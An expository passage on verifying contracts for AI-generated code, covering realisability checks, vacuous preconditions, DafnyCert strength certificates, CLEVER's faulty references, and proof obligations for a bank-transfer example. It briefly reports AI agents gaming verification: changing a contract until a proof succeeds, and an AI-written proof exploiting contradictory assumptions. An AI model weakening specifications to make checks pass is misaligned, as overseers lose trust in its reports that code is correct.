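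An executable program is also stronger evidence than a proof of the formula alone, because Lean's standard axioms make it possible to prove that a result exists without giving a way to compute it. For example, a contract might require an operation to report whether a given program ever finishes. For each program, either "yes" or "no" is correct, so the contract is feasible. But Turing showed in 1936 that no program can give the correct answer in every case.

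### A realisability checker and its proof in Coq

Gacek and colleagues also built a tool that tries to decide automatically whether a contract is realisable. The exact method behind it repeats two checks for runs of n = 0, 1, 2 and more steps.

- **Base check.** From some permitted starting state, the system can keep answering for n steps, whatever comes in.
- **Extension check.** Any run of n steps that obeys the contract can continue for one more step, whatever comes in.

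If the base check fails, no implementation exists. If both checks succeed for the same n, an implementation exists, because a system that can meet the contract for n steps can always meet it for one more.

This method's answers are always correct, but it may never reach one. For example, a contract might let a countdown start at any whole number from 0 upwards, but require it to fall by 1 at each step and never go below 0. Every such countdown eventually gets stuck at 0, so the contract is not realisable. But for any n, a countdown that starts at n lasts n steps, so the base check never fails.

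The base check is also too hard for solvers in practice, because its formula alternates between "for every input" and "there is a response" at each step. The tool therefore uses a simpler version, which requires that every permitted run of n steps from every permitted starting state can continue. This is stricter than necessary, because it rejects a contract if the system could reach a dead end, even if a sensible implementation would avoid it.

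Gacek and colleagues give an example that the simplified check gets wrong. The state is a whole number, the system may start anywhere, and the only rule is that it may not take any step from 0. A system that starts at 1 and stays there obeys the contract forever. But the contract also permits runs that end at 0, where the system is stuck. There is such a run for every n, so the check rejects the contract even though it is easy to implement.

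The researchers accepted this risk, and it caused no problems in their case studies. Of 20 components, the tool judged 11 realisable and 7 unrealisable, each in under two seconds, and timed out on the other 2. The researchers confirmed all 7 rejections by hand.

Katis and colleagues then formalised the method in Coq and proved that a contract has an implementation exactly when it has a viable starting state. They constructed the implementation by starting the system in that state and allowing only permitted moves that lead to another viable state. For the simplified check, they proved only that a "realisable" answer is correct, since an "unrealisable" answer can be wrong.

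The work in Coq exposed two mistakes in the earlier handwritten arguments. One theorem was missing the assumption that a permitted starting state exists, and the definition of a reachable state left out the starting states. Neither mistake affected the tool.

The Coq definitions printed in the paper contain another mistake, which a proof checker can't catch. The extension check should apply only to the given contract, but the printed condition must hold for every possible contract. Some contracts permit no moves, so the condition is false for every n. The theorem about "realisable" answers assumes that both checks succeed. This can never happen under the printed definition, so Coq would accept the theorem even if the method were wrong. The handwritten proof uses the intended definition, so the method is probably sound.

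A proof that a contract is realisable can be used to generate a program that meets it. *Synthesis from Assume-Guarantee Contracts using Skolemized Proofs of Realizability* (Katis, Fedyukovich and colleagues, 2016) presents a tool that uses such a proof to extract a function that picks a permitted response to each input, then translates the function into C. One example in the paper has two inputs, x and y. The output must be true if x ≤ y and false if x ≥ y. The contract is realisable if it assumes that x and y differ. Without that assumption, the output would have to be both true and false when they are equal.

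### Transferring money to oneself

The transfer contract has the same kind of flaw. Its precondition requires only n > 0, so it allows a client to name the same account as sender and receiver. From the starting balances of 5, 3 and 0, the clauses have these consequences for transfer(A, A, 2):

| Clause | Consequence |
| --- | --- |
| C6 | A holds at least 2, so the answer is "ok" |
| C3 | A ends with 5 − 2 = 3 |
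| C4 | B and C keep their 3 and 0 |
| C1 | The total stays at 8, so A ends with 8 − 3 − 0 = 5 |

A can't end with both 3 and 5, so the contract permits no result. The same conflict arises whenever an account sends itself an amount it can afford. In the starting state, five requests are impossible for A, one for each amount from 1 to 5, and three are impossible for B. Since the balances always add up to 8, every state the ledger can reach has exactly eight impossible requests.

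The contract is still satisfiable, because transfer(A, B, 2) can return "ok" and leave balances of 3, 5 and 0, which meets all six clauses. A team that tested only transfers between different accounts would miss the conflict.

No program can be proved to obey this contract. The obvious program subtracts 2 from the sender and then adds 2 to the receiver, so A ends with 5 and C3 fails. Another program might read both balances first, then write 3 for the sender and 7 for the receiver, so A would end with 7 and the bank would have created money. The first program is reasonable and the second has a serious bug, but verification fails for both. An AI agent could spend a long time rewriting good code when the fault is in the contract.

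A failed proof attempt doesn't show whether the statement was impossible to prove or just difficult. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) tested two AI provers on 20 flawed mathematical statements that could not be proved. Neither prover solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved 3 and the other 2, so most attempts still failed.

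There are two simple ways to repair the transfer contract.

**One option is to require different accounts.** The precondition becomes n > 0 ∧ sender ≠ receiver, and the six clauses stay the same. Callers must now make sure that the accounts differ. If a caller doesn't, the contract guarantees nothing, so a program that turned A's 5 units into 7 would still pass verification. This option can work inside a program if a verifier also checks every caller, but it is a poor choice for a public web service, where anyone can send any request.

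**Refuse self-transfers.** The precondition stays as it is, and C6 becomes

answer = ok ⇔ (sender ≠ receiver ∧ b(sender) ≥ n)

C5 then ensures that a refused self-transfer changes nothing. The bank has to check for this case. Clients may rely on the refusal, so the bank can't start accepting self-transfers later without changing the contract. Clients also can no longer assume that "refused" means the sender didn't have enough money.

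(A bank could instead answer "ok" and leave the balances alone, but C3 would then need an exception.)

With self-transfers refused, a short program shows that the contract is feasible. If the accounts differ and the sender holds at least n, the program moves n units and answers "ok". Otherwise it changes nothing and answers "refused". The proof goes through the clauses:

- C1 holds because the receiver gains what the sender loses.
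- C2 holds because the sender had at least n and no other balance falls.
- C3 and C4 hold because the program subtracts n from the sender and touches only the two named accounts.
- C5 holds because the "refused" branch changes nothing.
- C6 holds because the program tests exactly the condition in that clause.

The argument for C2 assumes that no balance is negative before the call. If B held −1, C5 would require a refused transfer to leave the balance at −1, which C2 forbids. Because C2 is an invariant, the same argument works after every call, and the contract is also realisable.

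### Impossible preconditions

A precondition can also exclude too many inputs. Suppose someone adds "n < 1" to the original precondition n > 0. No whole number meets both, so any statement that begins "for every allowed input" is vacuously true. One can then prove that the contradictory clauses C1 to C6 are feasible, and that a program that gives all the money to A obeys them. The contract is no longer satisfiable, however, so satisfiability is worth proving separately, even though it looks like the weakest of the three claims.

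Real cases are harder to spot. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a competition problem about an endless repeating sequence of letters whose shortest period is N. The formal version assumed that no number below N is a period. But 0 is below N, and every sequence matches itself when shifted by 0 places, so the assumptions contradicted each other. An AI-written proof derived the theorem from this contradiction without solving the problem. Lean's kernel correctly accepted the proof, because anything follows from a contradiction. The statement should have excluded only the numbers between 0 and N.

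Silva and colleagues check for vacuous contracts automatically. Their tool takes a small program that calls the operation on allowed inputs, adds the line "assert false" at the end, and tries to verify it with Dafny. Dafny can prove "false" only if the assumptions contradict each other, so the tool rejects the contract if the proof succeeds.

This check can miss a vacuous contract, because a solver doesn't find every proof that exists. For example, a precondition might require positive whole numbers a, b and c with a³ + b³ = c³. No such numbers exist, but the proof is difficult and a solver may well not find it. The contract would then pass the check. Silva and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and their certificates that a contract permits only one result assume that some input meets the precondition.

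One input that meets the precondition is enough to show that it can be met. The same tool generates such inputs for another purpose. Guessing inputs and discarding the unsuitable ones produced at least one for 3,432 of 3,910 Dafny methods, and using the precondition to construct them raised this to 3,771. The remaining 139 methods are not necessarily vacuous, because the search can miss valid inputs. Finding a single input is also a weak check, because a precondition that allows only the empty list would pass.

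### Why the certificate depends on the logic

A Lean proof that a contract is feasible shows that its feasibility follows from Lean's rules and axioms. If those rules and axioms contradicted each other, Lean could prove every statement, including that the original C1 to C6 are feasible. Lean can't rule out such a contradiction by itself because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Mathematicians can prove that Lean's logic is consistent, but only by assuming a stronger theory.

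Mathematicians have studied the standard axioms closely for decades, and few people worry that they contain a contradiction. Axioms added to a particular file are a more practical risk. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that anyone can "prove" a statement by citing an axiom that asserts it, and this hides whether the statement was satisfiable.

### Filtering machine-made specifications

Proving feasibility takes work, so a project that generates many contracts may use a filter that takes less. In *P³*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) present a method in which an AI plans a program and its correctness proof together. To test it, they used an automated pipeline to write Lean specifications for the main operations of 108 open-source libraries. For example, one specification for a library that stores configuration settings requires that looking up a key returns the value just set for it.

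The pipeline uses the original library to look for specifications that no program can satisfy. It runs the library on the project's own test inputs, records the outputs and translates them into Lean. Lean then checks each input-output pair against the specification. If any pair fails, the pipeline rejects or revises the specification.

Specifications that pass then get a quality score. Half of the score depends on how many deliberately altered versions of the library the specification rejects. The other half comes from a language model that looks for trivial or irrelevant statements. A library's specifications must score at least 80%, and all 108 libraries reached that threshold after revision.

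*P³*'s test against the original library is good at catching blunders, but it doesn't prove that a contract can be met. It shows only that the tested inputs have permitted results. The original transfer contract would pass if the bank's tests covered only transfers between different accounts. A single test of transfer(A, A, 2) would expose the conflict, whatever the bank's program did, because no output can satisfy all six clauses. Li and colleagues describe their filters as imperfect.

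*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) gives further evidence that tests help in checking AI-written contracts. Together, its tests exposed every defect in the contracts for 110 Dafny programs. In a few cases, where a precondition was too weak or a postcondition too strong, it helped to add statements that the verifier should reject.

A solution to one of *P³*'s tasks is stronger evidence that its specification can be met, because Lean has accepted both a program and a proof that the program meets the specification for every allowed input. The best combination of model and method solved 24 of the 108 library tasks (22.2%). When no model solves a task, the problem could be with either the models or the specification.

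## Proving that the contract is sufficient

A contract that can be met may still permit results that nobody wants. It is sufficient if it rules out enough results, which can mean that it guarantees some behaviour the interface promises, that it permits only one result, or that it gives callers what they need to prove their own code correct.

Each of these claims is a theorem. As before, s is any state that can arise, i is an input and o is an outcome. Promise is the behaviour people expect from the interface. Known is what the caller has established before the call, and Needed is what the caller's own proof relies on after it.

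| The contract is enough to | What somebody has to prove, for every s, i and o |
| --- | --- |
| guarantee a promise | Pre(s, i) ∧ Post(s, i, o) ⇒ Promise(s, i, o) |
| leave one result | Pre(s, i) ∧ Post(s, i, o₁) ∧ Post(s, i, o₂) ⇒ o₁ = o₂ |
| support a caller | Known(s, i) ⇒ Pre(s, i), and Known(s, i) ∧ Post(s, i, o) ⇒ Needed(s, i, o) |

A contract can pass one of these tests and fail another. C1 alone guarantees that transfers never create money, but it permits many other mistakes. A contract that permits only one result contains everything a caller could need to know about that result, because the program must return it. Such a contract can still break a promise, because that result may be wrong.

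### Deriving a promise from invariants

Some promises follow from the clauses of a single operation. For example, the transfer contract doesn't need C2, the clause that forbids negative balances. If no balance is negative before a call, the other clauses ensure that none is negative afterwards, because only an accepted transfer lowers a balance, and its sender must hold at least n. A team could delete C2 and prove it as a theorem instead, though keeping it lets a non-programmer see the promise directly.

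Proving a promise about every sequence of calls often requires invariants stronger than the promise itself. Suppose the bank promises that no account ever holds more than 8 units. Induction on that statement alone fails, because balances of 8, 8 and 0 satisfy it, and transfer(A, B, 1) would then give B 9. The ledger never reaches those balances, but the proof needs an invariant that rules them out. The invariants from C1 and C2, that the total is always 8 and no balance is negative, are enough, because each balance is 8 minus the sum of the other two and is therefore at most 8.

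*The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) uses an AI agent, AI-GREEMENT, to find such invariants for protocols that keep several copies of a system in agreement. Experts write the promise in advance. For these protocols, it is linearizability. Even when many clients send requests at once, the answers must match those from running the requests one at a time in some order. If one request finished before another began, it must come first in that order. The agent writes a formal specification of the protocol, works out invariants and tries to prove in Lean that the specification guarantees linearizability. When a proof gets stuck, the agent can look for an execution that breaks the promise.

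AI-GREEMENT found that the rules of one protocol, EPaxos Revisited, let two copies execute conflicting commands in opposite orders. In the bank, B might ask to send its 3 units to C and also to A. One copy of the ledger would pay C and refuse the payment to A, and another would pay A and refuse the payment to C.

A proof can get stuck for several reasons, and the easy response for an AI agent is to change the contract until the proof succeeds. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) presents PROVE, a system that connects the contracts of C functions to the written requirements of a whole library and has rules against changing contracts in this way. If the proof lacks a lemma, the agent keeps the contract and continues. If the agent suspects the contract is wrong, it must reassess the informal argument and try to build a counterexample before it revises anything. If the code is wrong, the agent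 reports the bug.

### Counting what the transfer contract permits

The ledger is small enough to count every permitted result by hand. Suppose transfer(A, B, 2) is called with balances of 5, 3 and 0. A result consists of an answer and three new balances. C1 keeps the total at 8 and C2 forbids negative balances, so there are 45 ways to divide the 8 units among the three accounts. Each of these can occur with either of the two possible answers, so C1 and C2 permit 90 results.

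C3 applies only if the answer is "ok". A must then end with 3, which leaves 5 units to divide between B and C in 6 ways. With the 45 "refused" results, 51 results remain. C4 keeps C at 0, which leaves one "ok" result and nine "refused" ones. C5 removes every "refused" result except the one that changes nothing. C6 removes that one because A has enough for the transfer.

| Clauses | Permitted results | A wrong program that obeys them |
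| --- | --- | --- |
| C1 and C2 | 90 | Moves everyone's money to A and answers "ok" |
| C1 to C3 | 51 | Pays the third account instead of the receiver |
| C1 to C4 | 10 | Answers "refused" but moves all the sender's money to the receiver |
| C1 to C5 | 2 | Refuses every request |
| C1 to C6 | 1 | None |

The size of each drop doesn't show how much a clause matters. C6 removes a single result, but without it the bank could refuse every transfer. The drops also depend on the order in which the clauses come. It is more informative to start from the complete contract and leave out one clause at a time:

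| Clause left out | Permitted results for transfer(A, B, 2) |
| --- | --- |
| C1 | Infinitely many |
| C2 | 1 |
| C3 | 9 |
| C4 | 6 |
| C5 | 1 |
| C6 | 2 |

Leaving out C2 changes nothing, because C2 follows from the other clauses. C5 matters only when the bank refuses a transfer. For example, B can't afford transfer(B, C, 4), and the complete contract permits one result. Without C5 it permits four, because the bank could leave B with 3, 2, 1 or 0 units and give the rest to C.

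The general claim needs a proof because counting one request at a time can't cover every request in every ledger. Under the version of C6 that refuses self-transfers, any two results that the contract permits for the same request have the same answer, because C6 determines it from the request and the old balances. If the answer is "refused", C5 sets every balance to its old value. If it is "ok", C3 fixes the sender's balance, C4 fixes the third account's, and C1 then fixes the receiver's. The two results are therefore equal.

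The original contract, which contradicts itself on self-transfers, also passes this test. For transfer(A, A, 2), the five rows of the first table would read 90, 51, 1, 1 and 0. The contract permits no result for this call, so it cannot permit two different ones. The theorem establishes that there is at most one result, so the contract still needs a separate proof that it can be met.

### Calling the same operation twice

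Silva and colleagues built DafnyCert to answer this question automatically for Dafny contracts. For an input x, let A(x) be the set of outputs that the postcondition permits. An output includes any state that the operation changes. A contract is strong if at least one input meets the precondition and A(x) has exactly one member for every input that meets it. A contract is weak if A(x) has more than one member for some input that meets the precondition.

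To prove that a contract is strong, DafnyCert generates a harness, a small program that calls the operation M twice. P is the precondition of M. Simplified, the harness looks like this:

```
method Check(x1, x2) returns (y1, y2)
  requires P(x1) && P(x2) && x1 == x2
  ensures  y1 == y2
{
  y1 := M(x1);
  y2 := M(x2);
}
```

When Dafny verifies code that calls M, it uses M's postcondition and ignores M's body. Silva and colleagues consider only deterministic operations, so two runs of M on the same input always give the same output, but Dafny can't use that fact in the proof. It can prove that y1 equals y2 only if the postcondition allows just one output for that input. The proof is therefore about the contract, and it would go through unchanged if somebody replaced the body of M with any other code that obeys the contract.

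If M changes data, each call works on its own copy, because otherwise the first transfer would change the balances for the second. The harness compares the final states as well as the answers. C6 alone determines the answer to a transfer, so a harness that compared only answers would accept a contract containing only C6.

The harness shows that A(x) has at most one member, and the verified program that comes with each certificate shows that it has at least one. Neither shows that some input meets the precondition, so this remains an assumption.

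Dafny sometimes fails to prove the equality even though the contract is strong. For example, addPairwise returns the sums of neighbouring numbers in a list, and its contract fixes the length of the result and the value of every element. Dafny can prove that the two results agree at each position, but it needs a few lines of hints to prove that the two lists are equal. These hints can't make a weak contract pass, because DafnyCert rejects hints that assume anything unproved.

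An earlier harness, from the benchmark VeriEquivBench, makes only one real call and compares the result with an arbitrary value that it assumes meets the postcondition. The logic is the same, but Dafny loses background facts about the arbitrary value, such as the fact that an array existed before the call. On the same set of contracts, the earlier harness proved 453 strong and DafnyCert's proved 515.

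*SpecAgent* (2026) uses a similar two-call test for contracts of C functions, and treats a failed proof as evidence that the contract is weak. DafnyCert's results suggest how reliable that evidence is. Its harness failed on 3,395 contracts, of which only 72 later turned out to be strong, so about 98% of the failures came from weak contracts. That figure is so high partly because most contracts in the collection were weak. Those 72 were 12% of the 587 strong contracts, so a failed proof would be much weaker evidence in a collection of mostly strong contracts.

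### Proving that a contract is weak

A failed proof can't certify that a contract is weak. DafnyCert's certificate of weakness instead contains a second program that Dafny has also verified against the unchanged contract, and an allowed input on which the two programs return different outputs. Both outputs meet the postcondition, so A(x) has at least two members for that input. DafnyCert finds the second program by making small changes to the first, then runs both on many generated inputs to find one where their outputs differ.

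The method AddMinimumRungs shows how much a contract can leave out. It receives the heights of a ladder's rungs and the longest step that a climber can take, and should return the smallest number of extra rungs that makes the ladder climbable. The postcondition is only

result ≥ 0

DafnyCert's second program ignores the ladder and always returns 0. The certificate uses a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a longest step of 1, for which the original program correctly returns 462 and the second returns 0. Dafny has verified both programs against this contract, which VeriEquivBench had labelled strong.

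A strong contract could require the result to equal a sum over all the gaps, where each gap contributes (gap − 1) ÷ step, rounded down. The gap from the floor to height 463 contributes 462. A postcondition that requires the best answer is harder to write than one that requires a plausible answer, because it has to exclude every other plausible answer. Agarwal and colleagues saw the same omission in a contract that GPT-5.3-Codex wrote for the problem of finding the rectangle with the smallest ratio of squared perimeter to area. The contract required a valid rectangle but not the smallest ratio.

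A validator checks each certificate, so nobody has to trust the program or person that produced it. Certificates follow a template that leaves only a few marked regions for proof hints, the second program and its input. The validator regenerates the template from the original file, checks that everything outside those regions is identical, rejects any unproved assumption, and runs Dafny again. Users still have to trust the validator and Dafny, including Dafny's compiler for certificates of weakness.

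This makes it safe to use an AI for the difficult cases. DafnyCert certified 3,570 of 3,910 methods automatically (91.3%). Silva and colleagues completed four of the other 340 by hand and gave the remaining 336 to a Claude Code agent running Claude Sonnet 5. The validator eventually accepted a certificate for every one, at a cost of about $0.27 per method.

### How often contracts are weak

The 3,910 methods come from two collections. Dafny-Synthesis contains programs that GPT-4 and PaLM-2 wrote for simple tasks, with strength labels from human annotators. VeriEquivBench contains LeetCode problems that a language model translated into Dafny.

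| Collection | Methods | Strong | Weak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dafny-Synthesis | 218 | 167 | 51 |
| VeriEquivBench | 3,692 | 420 | 3,272 |
| Both | 3,910 | 587 | 3,323 |

All 3,910 programs had passed verification, 85% of them against a weak contract. That share isn't an estimate of how often AI-written contracts are weak in general, because VeriEquivBench asked its model for one strong and one weak contract per problem. The share in Dafny-Synthesis is 23%. Both collections also consist of short exercises rather than industrial code.

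The comparison with existing labels is more informative about how well people and models judge contracts. VeriEquivBench labels whole files, so the fairest comparison uses files with a single method. Of the 359 contracts in these files labelled strong, 252 (70%) are weak. The human annotators of Dafny-Synthesis did much better, but 19 of the roughly 185 contracts they labelled strong are weak.

Silva and colleagues read ten of the 88 single-method contracts that VeriEquivBench labels weak but DafnyCert proved strong, and all ten matched their task descriptions. In five of those cases, the contract labelled strong for the same task had no postcondition. VeriEquivBench's labels record which step of its pipeline produced a contract, and nobody had checked the labels against the contracts themselves.

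### Comparing with a reference contract

One way to test a new contract is to prove it equivalent to an existing contract that is already trusted. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a benchmark of 161 programming tasks. For each task, a model must read an English description, write a specification in Lean and prove it equivalent to a hidden, human-written specification. The model must then write a program and prove that it meets the hidden specification. In the original tests, the best systems completed one task.

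People spent an average of 25 minutes on each hidden specification in the CLEVER benchmark and another 15 minutes reviewing it. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited these specifications with agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, and still found errors in 80 of the 161. CLEVER's creators reviewed each finding and accepted them all.

Problem 72 asks for a function that returns true exactly when a list is a palindrome and its sum is at most w. The reference has four clauses:

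- if the result is true, the list is a palindrome
- if the result is true, the sum is at most w
- if the list is not a palindrome, the result is false
- if the sum is more than w, the result is false

The last two clauses only restate the first two. No clause ever requires the result to be true, so a function that always returns false meets the specification. Thakur and colleagues use these clauses to show how a specification can avoid giving away the program. For problem 110, a function that always returns "YES" also meets the specification.

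Of the 80 faulty references, 48 contained an easy mistake in Lean's notation, such as missing brackets or "and" instead of "if ... then". The others misstated the task; one specified the smallest prime instead of the largest.

A new contract proved equivalent to a reference that contains such an error has the same error. GPT-5.4 and Kimi wrote three specifications that repeated the reference's mistake, and Lean accepted the proofs that they were equivalent to the reference. GPT-5.4 noticed the mistake in one of them in a later run, when it also had test cases.

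Two other accepted proofs were vacuous. CLEVER treats two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs meet both on all inputs, so all specifications that no program can meet are equivalent. The original transfer contract contradicts itself on self-transfers, so no program can meet it. It would therefore count as equivalent to a contract with the same contradiction that let the bank steal from every transfer between different accounts. Comparing the two specifications separately on each input would avoid this.

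The test also rejects good contracts. Over its three runs, Claude wrote a reasonable specification for 159 of the 161 tasks but proved only 67 equivalent to the reference. The agents judged what was reasonable, and the researchers inspected Claude's arguments. When a reasonable specification was not proved equivalent, the reference was usually faulty. In 13 tasks, the reference was sound but the description allowed another reading. In two of those, the reference accepted the right items in any order, while the generated specifications required the original order.

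*VerusEval* (2026) makes this kind of disagreement easier to diagnose by splitting equivalence into two questions: whether the reference permits everything the new contract permits, and whether the reverse is true. If only the first holds, the new contract is stricter than the reference, and if only the second holds, it is looser. Of the 22 alternative readings in Claude's first run, 15 were stricter and one was looser.

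Writing a verified program was a poor way to discover the faulty references. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of them, most often when the fault had weakened the specification and so made it easier to meet.

### What callers need

A caller may need less than a complete description of the result. Suppose a program sends 2 units from A to B and then sends them back. C1, C3 and C4 are enough to prove that if both answers are "ok", the balances are the same as before. Proving that both transfers succeed from starting balances of 5, 3 and 0 also requires C6, because without it the bank may refuse either transfer.

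*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a contract that is too weak for its callers. A function returns the largest number in a list, but its postcondition requires only that the result be at least as large as every element. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the postcondition permits 100. The function's code is correct, but a caller can't prove that the result is in the list, because the caller's proof may use only the contract.

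When verifiers check a caller, they use the called function's contract instead of its code, partly to save work. *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds contracts to ESBMC, a tool that unrolls each loop up to a fixed number of rounds and turns the whole program into one formula. If a program calls a function ten times, the formula contains ten copies of the function's loops. With contracts, ESBMC checks the function once and replaces each call with a stand-in that may return anything the contract permits. On one test with ten calls and 20 loop rounds, the method with contracts took 12.5 seconds, while the ordinary method had not finished after 120 seconds.

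Wang and colleagues proved in Lean that this replacement is safe. If a function satisfies its contract, any property that holds for every result the contract permits also holds for the function's actual result. The proof is short because the actual result is one of the permitted ones. The proof treats the function as a mathematical mapping from one state to another, and leaves out loops, C's memory and ESBMC's own code.

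The researchers therefore tested the tool itself by making five changes to a small example. Two changes caused errors, which ESBMC found both when it checked the whole program and when it used contracts. Another change weakened the postcondition of a correct function but left its code alone. The whole program still passed, but the check with contracts reported an error because the stand-in returned a result that the real function never produces.

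A weak contract can let wrong code inside the function pass verification without warning. It can also cause correct code that calls the function to fail verification, which somebody will notice. Trying to verify real callers is therefore a useful test of a contract, though it finds only the weaknesses that matter to those callers.

Wang and colleagues encountered this problem with the memory allocator of FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices. The allocator hands out pieces of a fixed array and keeps a counter of how much it has used. The first contract required only that the counter rise after a successful request. That wasn't enough to prove that two pieces never overlap, or that the memory runs out when it should. A stronger contract specified the exact increase and the position of each piece, and ESBMC then proved all the callers' properties.

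Even the stronger contract isn't strong in DafnyCert's sense, because it lets the allocator fail at any time as long as the counter stays the same. An allocator that fails every request would satisfy it. One of the callers' proofs had to assume that the first request succeeded.

Callers learn almost nothing from a contract with no postcondition. In the duplets benchmark, one function's contract lists what the function may change but doesn't describe the result. A caller learns only what stayed the same, and ESBMC couldn't prove the property that the benchmark was about. The original benchmarks had never checked such properties. Every benchmark passed, and still passed when its property was negated.

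*Order Maintenance in Worst-Case Constant Time, Verified* (2026) uses a contract between two halves of a large Lean proof. The program keeps items in order and reorganises them in small steps. One half relies on each reorganisation finishing on time. The contract states that a new reorganisation has at most J units of work left and that every step reduces this number. It doesn't specify which steps the reorganisation takes, and the half that relies on the contract doesn't need that information. The researchers could prove each half without using the internal details of the other, although the half that meets the contract took 14,807 lines.

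### When one result is the wrong target

A database that receives several transactions at once may process them in any order, as long as the result matches running them one after another. *Complete CALM* (2026) describes this with a specification that permits every such order. Requiring one particular order would restrict the database without helping its users.

Suppose the bank adds an operation that lists the accounts with money in them. If the balances are 5, 3 and 0, it may return either A, B or B, A. DafnyCert would correctly certify this contract as weak, but the contract doesn't need repair. The team could instead prove a looser theorem, that any two permitted lists contain the same accounts.

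*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) covers both situations by defining a postcondition as precise if it permits only intended outputs, however many there are. This is the theorem about promises from the start of this section, where the promise is that the output is an intended one. Somebody still has to describe the intended outputs. If each input has only one intended output, a single known answer is enough, and the tool can search for any other output that the postcondition accepts. DafnyCert's harness works without even that answer, so it can run on thousands of methods without human help.

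Random results need a different kind of contract. Silva and colleagues exclude randomised methods because a single program could return different outputs for the same input, so different outputs would no longer show that two programs behave differently. A contract for a lottery might permit any ticket to win, but a program that always picks ticket 1 would satisfy it. To require fairness, the contract must include a statement about probabilities, because no restriction on the result of a single draw is enough.

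Freedom left by a specification can also be harmless within one program but harmful when two programs interact. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) calls a step of a protocol a fork if the specification permits two or more next states. Two programs can both conform to the specification and choose different next states. If two banks exchange messages under such a protocol, each bank's program may be correct by itself while the banks' records disagree.

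Giving the contract to several AI models and checking that their programs behave alike doesn't prove that the contract is sufficient. *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026) found that capable programmers and models often choose the same conventional solution without any specification. In its experiments, the implementers agreed on every decision that the specification fixed, even when they didn't have the specification. Several models would probably write the same correct program for a method named AddMinimumRungs, even though its contract accepts a program that always returns 0.

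Finally, a contract can permit exactly one result for each request and still be wrong. Suppose somebody writes ">" for "≥" in C6, so that the bank accepts a transfer only if the sender holds more than n. Every request still has exactly one permitted result, and the proofs still succeed. But the bank must now refuse transfer(A, B, 5), and nobody can empty an account. DafnyCert certified one contract in Dafny-Synthesis as strong, though the human annotators had labelled it weak. Silva and colleagues checked it by hand and found that it allowed only one behaviour, but not the one the task described.

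## Proving that the generated code obeys the contract

A contract gives no protection until someone proves that a particular program obeys it. For an interface that keeps state, such as the bank, there are four kinds of proof obligation. In the table, Inv is the invariant, s is the state before a call, i is the input, o is the outcome the code produces, and s′ is the new state.

| Obligation | What somebody has to prove |
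| --- | --- |
| The invariant holds at the start | Inv(s₀) for every starting state s₀ |
| Each operation preserves it | Inv(s) ∧ Pre(s, i) ⇒ Inv(s′) |
| Each operation delivers its result | Inv(s) ∧ Pre(s, i) ⇒ Post(s, i, o) |
| Each operation finishes | If Inv(s) ∧ Pre(s, i), every loop in the code ends |

The last three rows assume that the invariant holds before the call. If one operation breaks it, the proofs about the other operations no longer apply, even if their code is correct.

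### One obligation for transfer

Suppose an AI writes this code for the version of the contract that refuses self-transfers:

```
transfer(sender, receiver, n):
  if sender ≠ receiver and b[sender] ≥ n:
    b[sender]   := b[sender] − n
    b[receiver] := b[receiver] + n
    return ok
  return refused
```

One obligation is to show that transfer preserves the invariant "no balance is negative". If the code returns "refused", it has changed nothing, so the invariant still holds. If it returns "ok", Hoare's assignment rule turns the condition wanted afterwards into three conditions on the old balances:

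- b(sender) − n ≥ 0
- b(receiver) + n ≥ 0
- b(third account) ≥ 0

The first follows from the test b[sender] ≥ n, which the code has just made. The second follows from the invariant and the precondition n > 0, and the third from the invariant alone.

If the AI had forgotten the test b[sender] ≥ n, the proof would fail at the first condition, which is false when B holds 3 and n is 4, because 3 − 4 is −1. The AI could use that failure to find what to fix.

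Transfer has no loop, so it finishes. Suppose the bank adds an operation that carries out a list of transfers in order. The list can have any length, so a verifier can't check the loop one round at a time. Somebody has to supply a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the first round and that every round keeps true. "No balance is negative and the total is 8" works, because each round is an ordinary transfer.

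To prove that the loop ends, somebody also has to name a whole number that falls in every round and can't go below zero. The number of transfers left on the list works. Suppose the AI changes the loop to retry each refused transfer until it succeeds. A refusal leaves the number unchanged, so the proof fails. If B holds 3 and the first transfer would take 4 from B, the loop runs forever. The proofs about balances would all still succeed, because they cover only runs that finish.

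### Writing, checking and repairing

An AI agent usually writes the code and the proof, runs the checker, reads the errors and tries again until the checker accepts both. Fang and Xiong (2026) used this loop in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* to build an interpreter for 47 instructions of RISC-V, an open processor design. The interpreter does in software what the processor would do in hardware.

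One agent turned the text of the instruction manual into a plan listing the data types, the functions and the properties to prove. A second agent wrote the functions in Rocq, and a third wrote the formal properties and their proofs. When Rocq rejected something, the responsible agent received the error and the proof state, a list of what remained to be proved. After a fixed number of failed repairs, the agent stopped patching the proof and checked whether the theorem, the function and the types matched the original requirement.

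Several of the theorems are preservation obligations. For example, if register 0 reads as zero before an instruction, it reads as zero afterwards. Others are frame conditions, such as the requirement that an instruction leave memory unchanged if it doesn't access memory. The agents proved these properties for the individual instructions and then for the function that executes any instruction.

The agents, using Claude Opus 4.7, finished within 30 minutes without human help. They wrote 1,859 lines of Rocq, about half of them properties and proofs, and a tool translated the functions into 2,848 lines of C++. Another 88 lines of unverified C++ handle input and output. When Fang and Xiong repeated the task with Dafny, the agent wrote 2,070 lines in 30 minutes but didn't complete the verification. Dafny's solver kept timing out without showing what was wrong, whereas Rocq's proof states gave the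 agent something specific to repair. Fang and Xiong conclude that Rocq suits AI agents better, but they compared only one run of each on one project.

A more serious limitation is that the agents also wrote the theorems, and nobody reviewed them. One theorem requires only that the address after a certain jump instruction be even, so an instruction that always jumped to address 0 would satisfy it. The plan also called for a theorem with the exact address, which would rule out that error, but only if the agent formalised it correctly. The finished program passed all 265 tests, though a model had written those too. It also ran 98.2 million fuzzing inputs without crashing or hanging, but a program that does neither can still give wrong answers.

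### How much agents can prove

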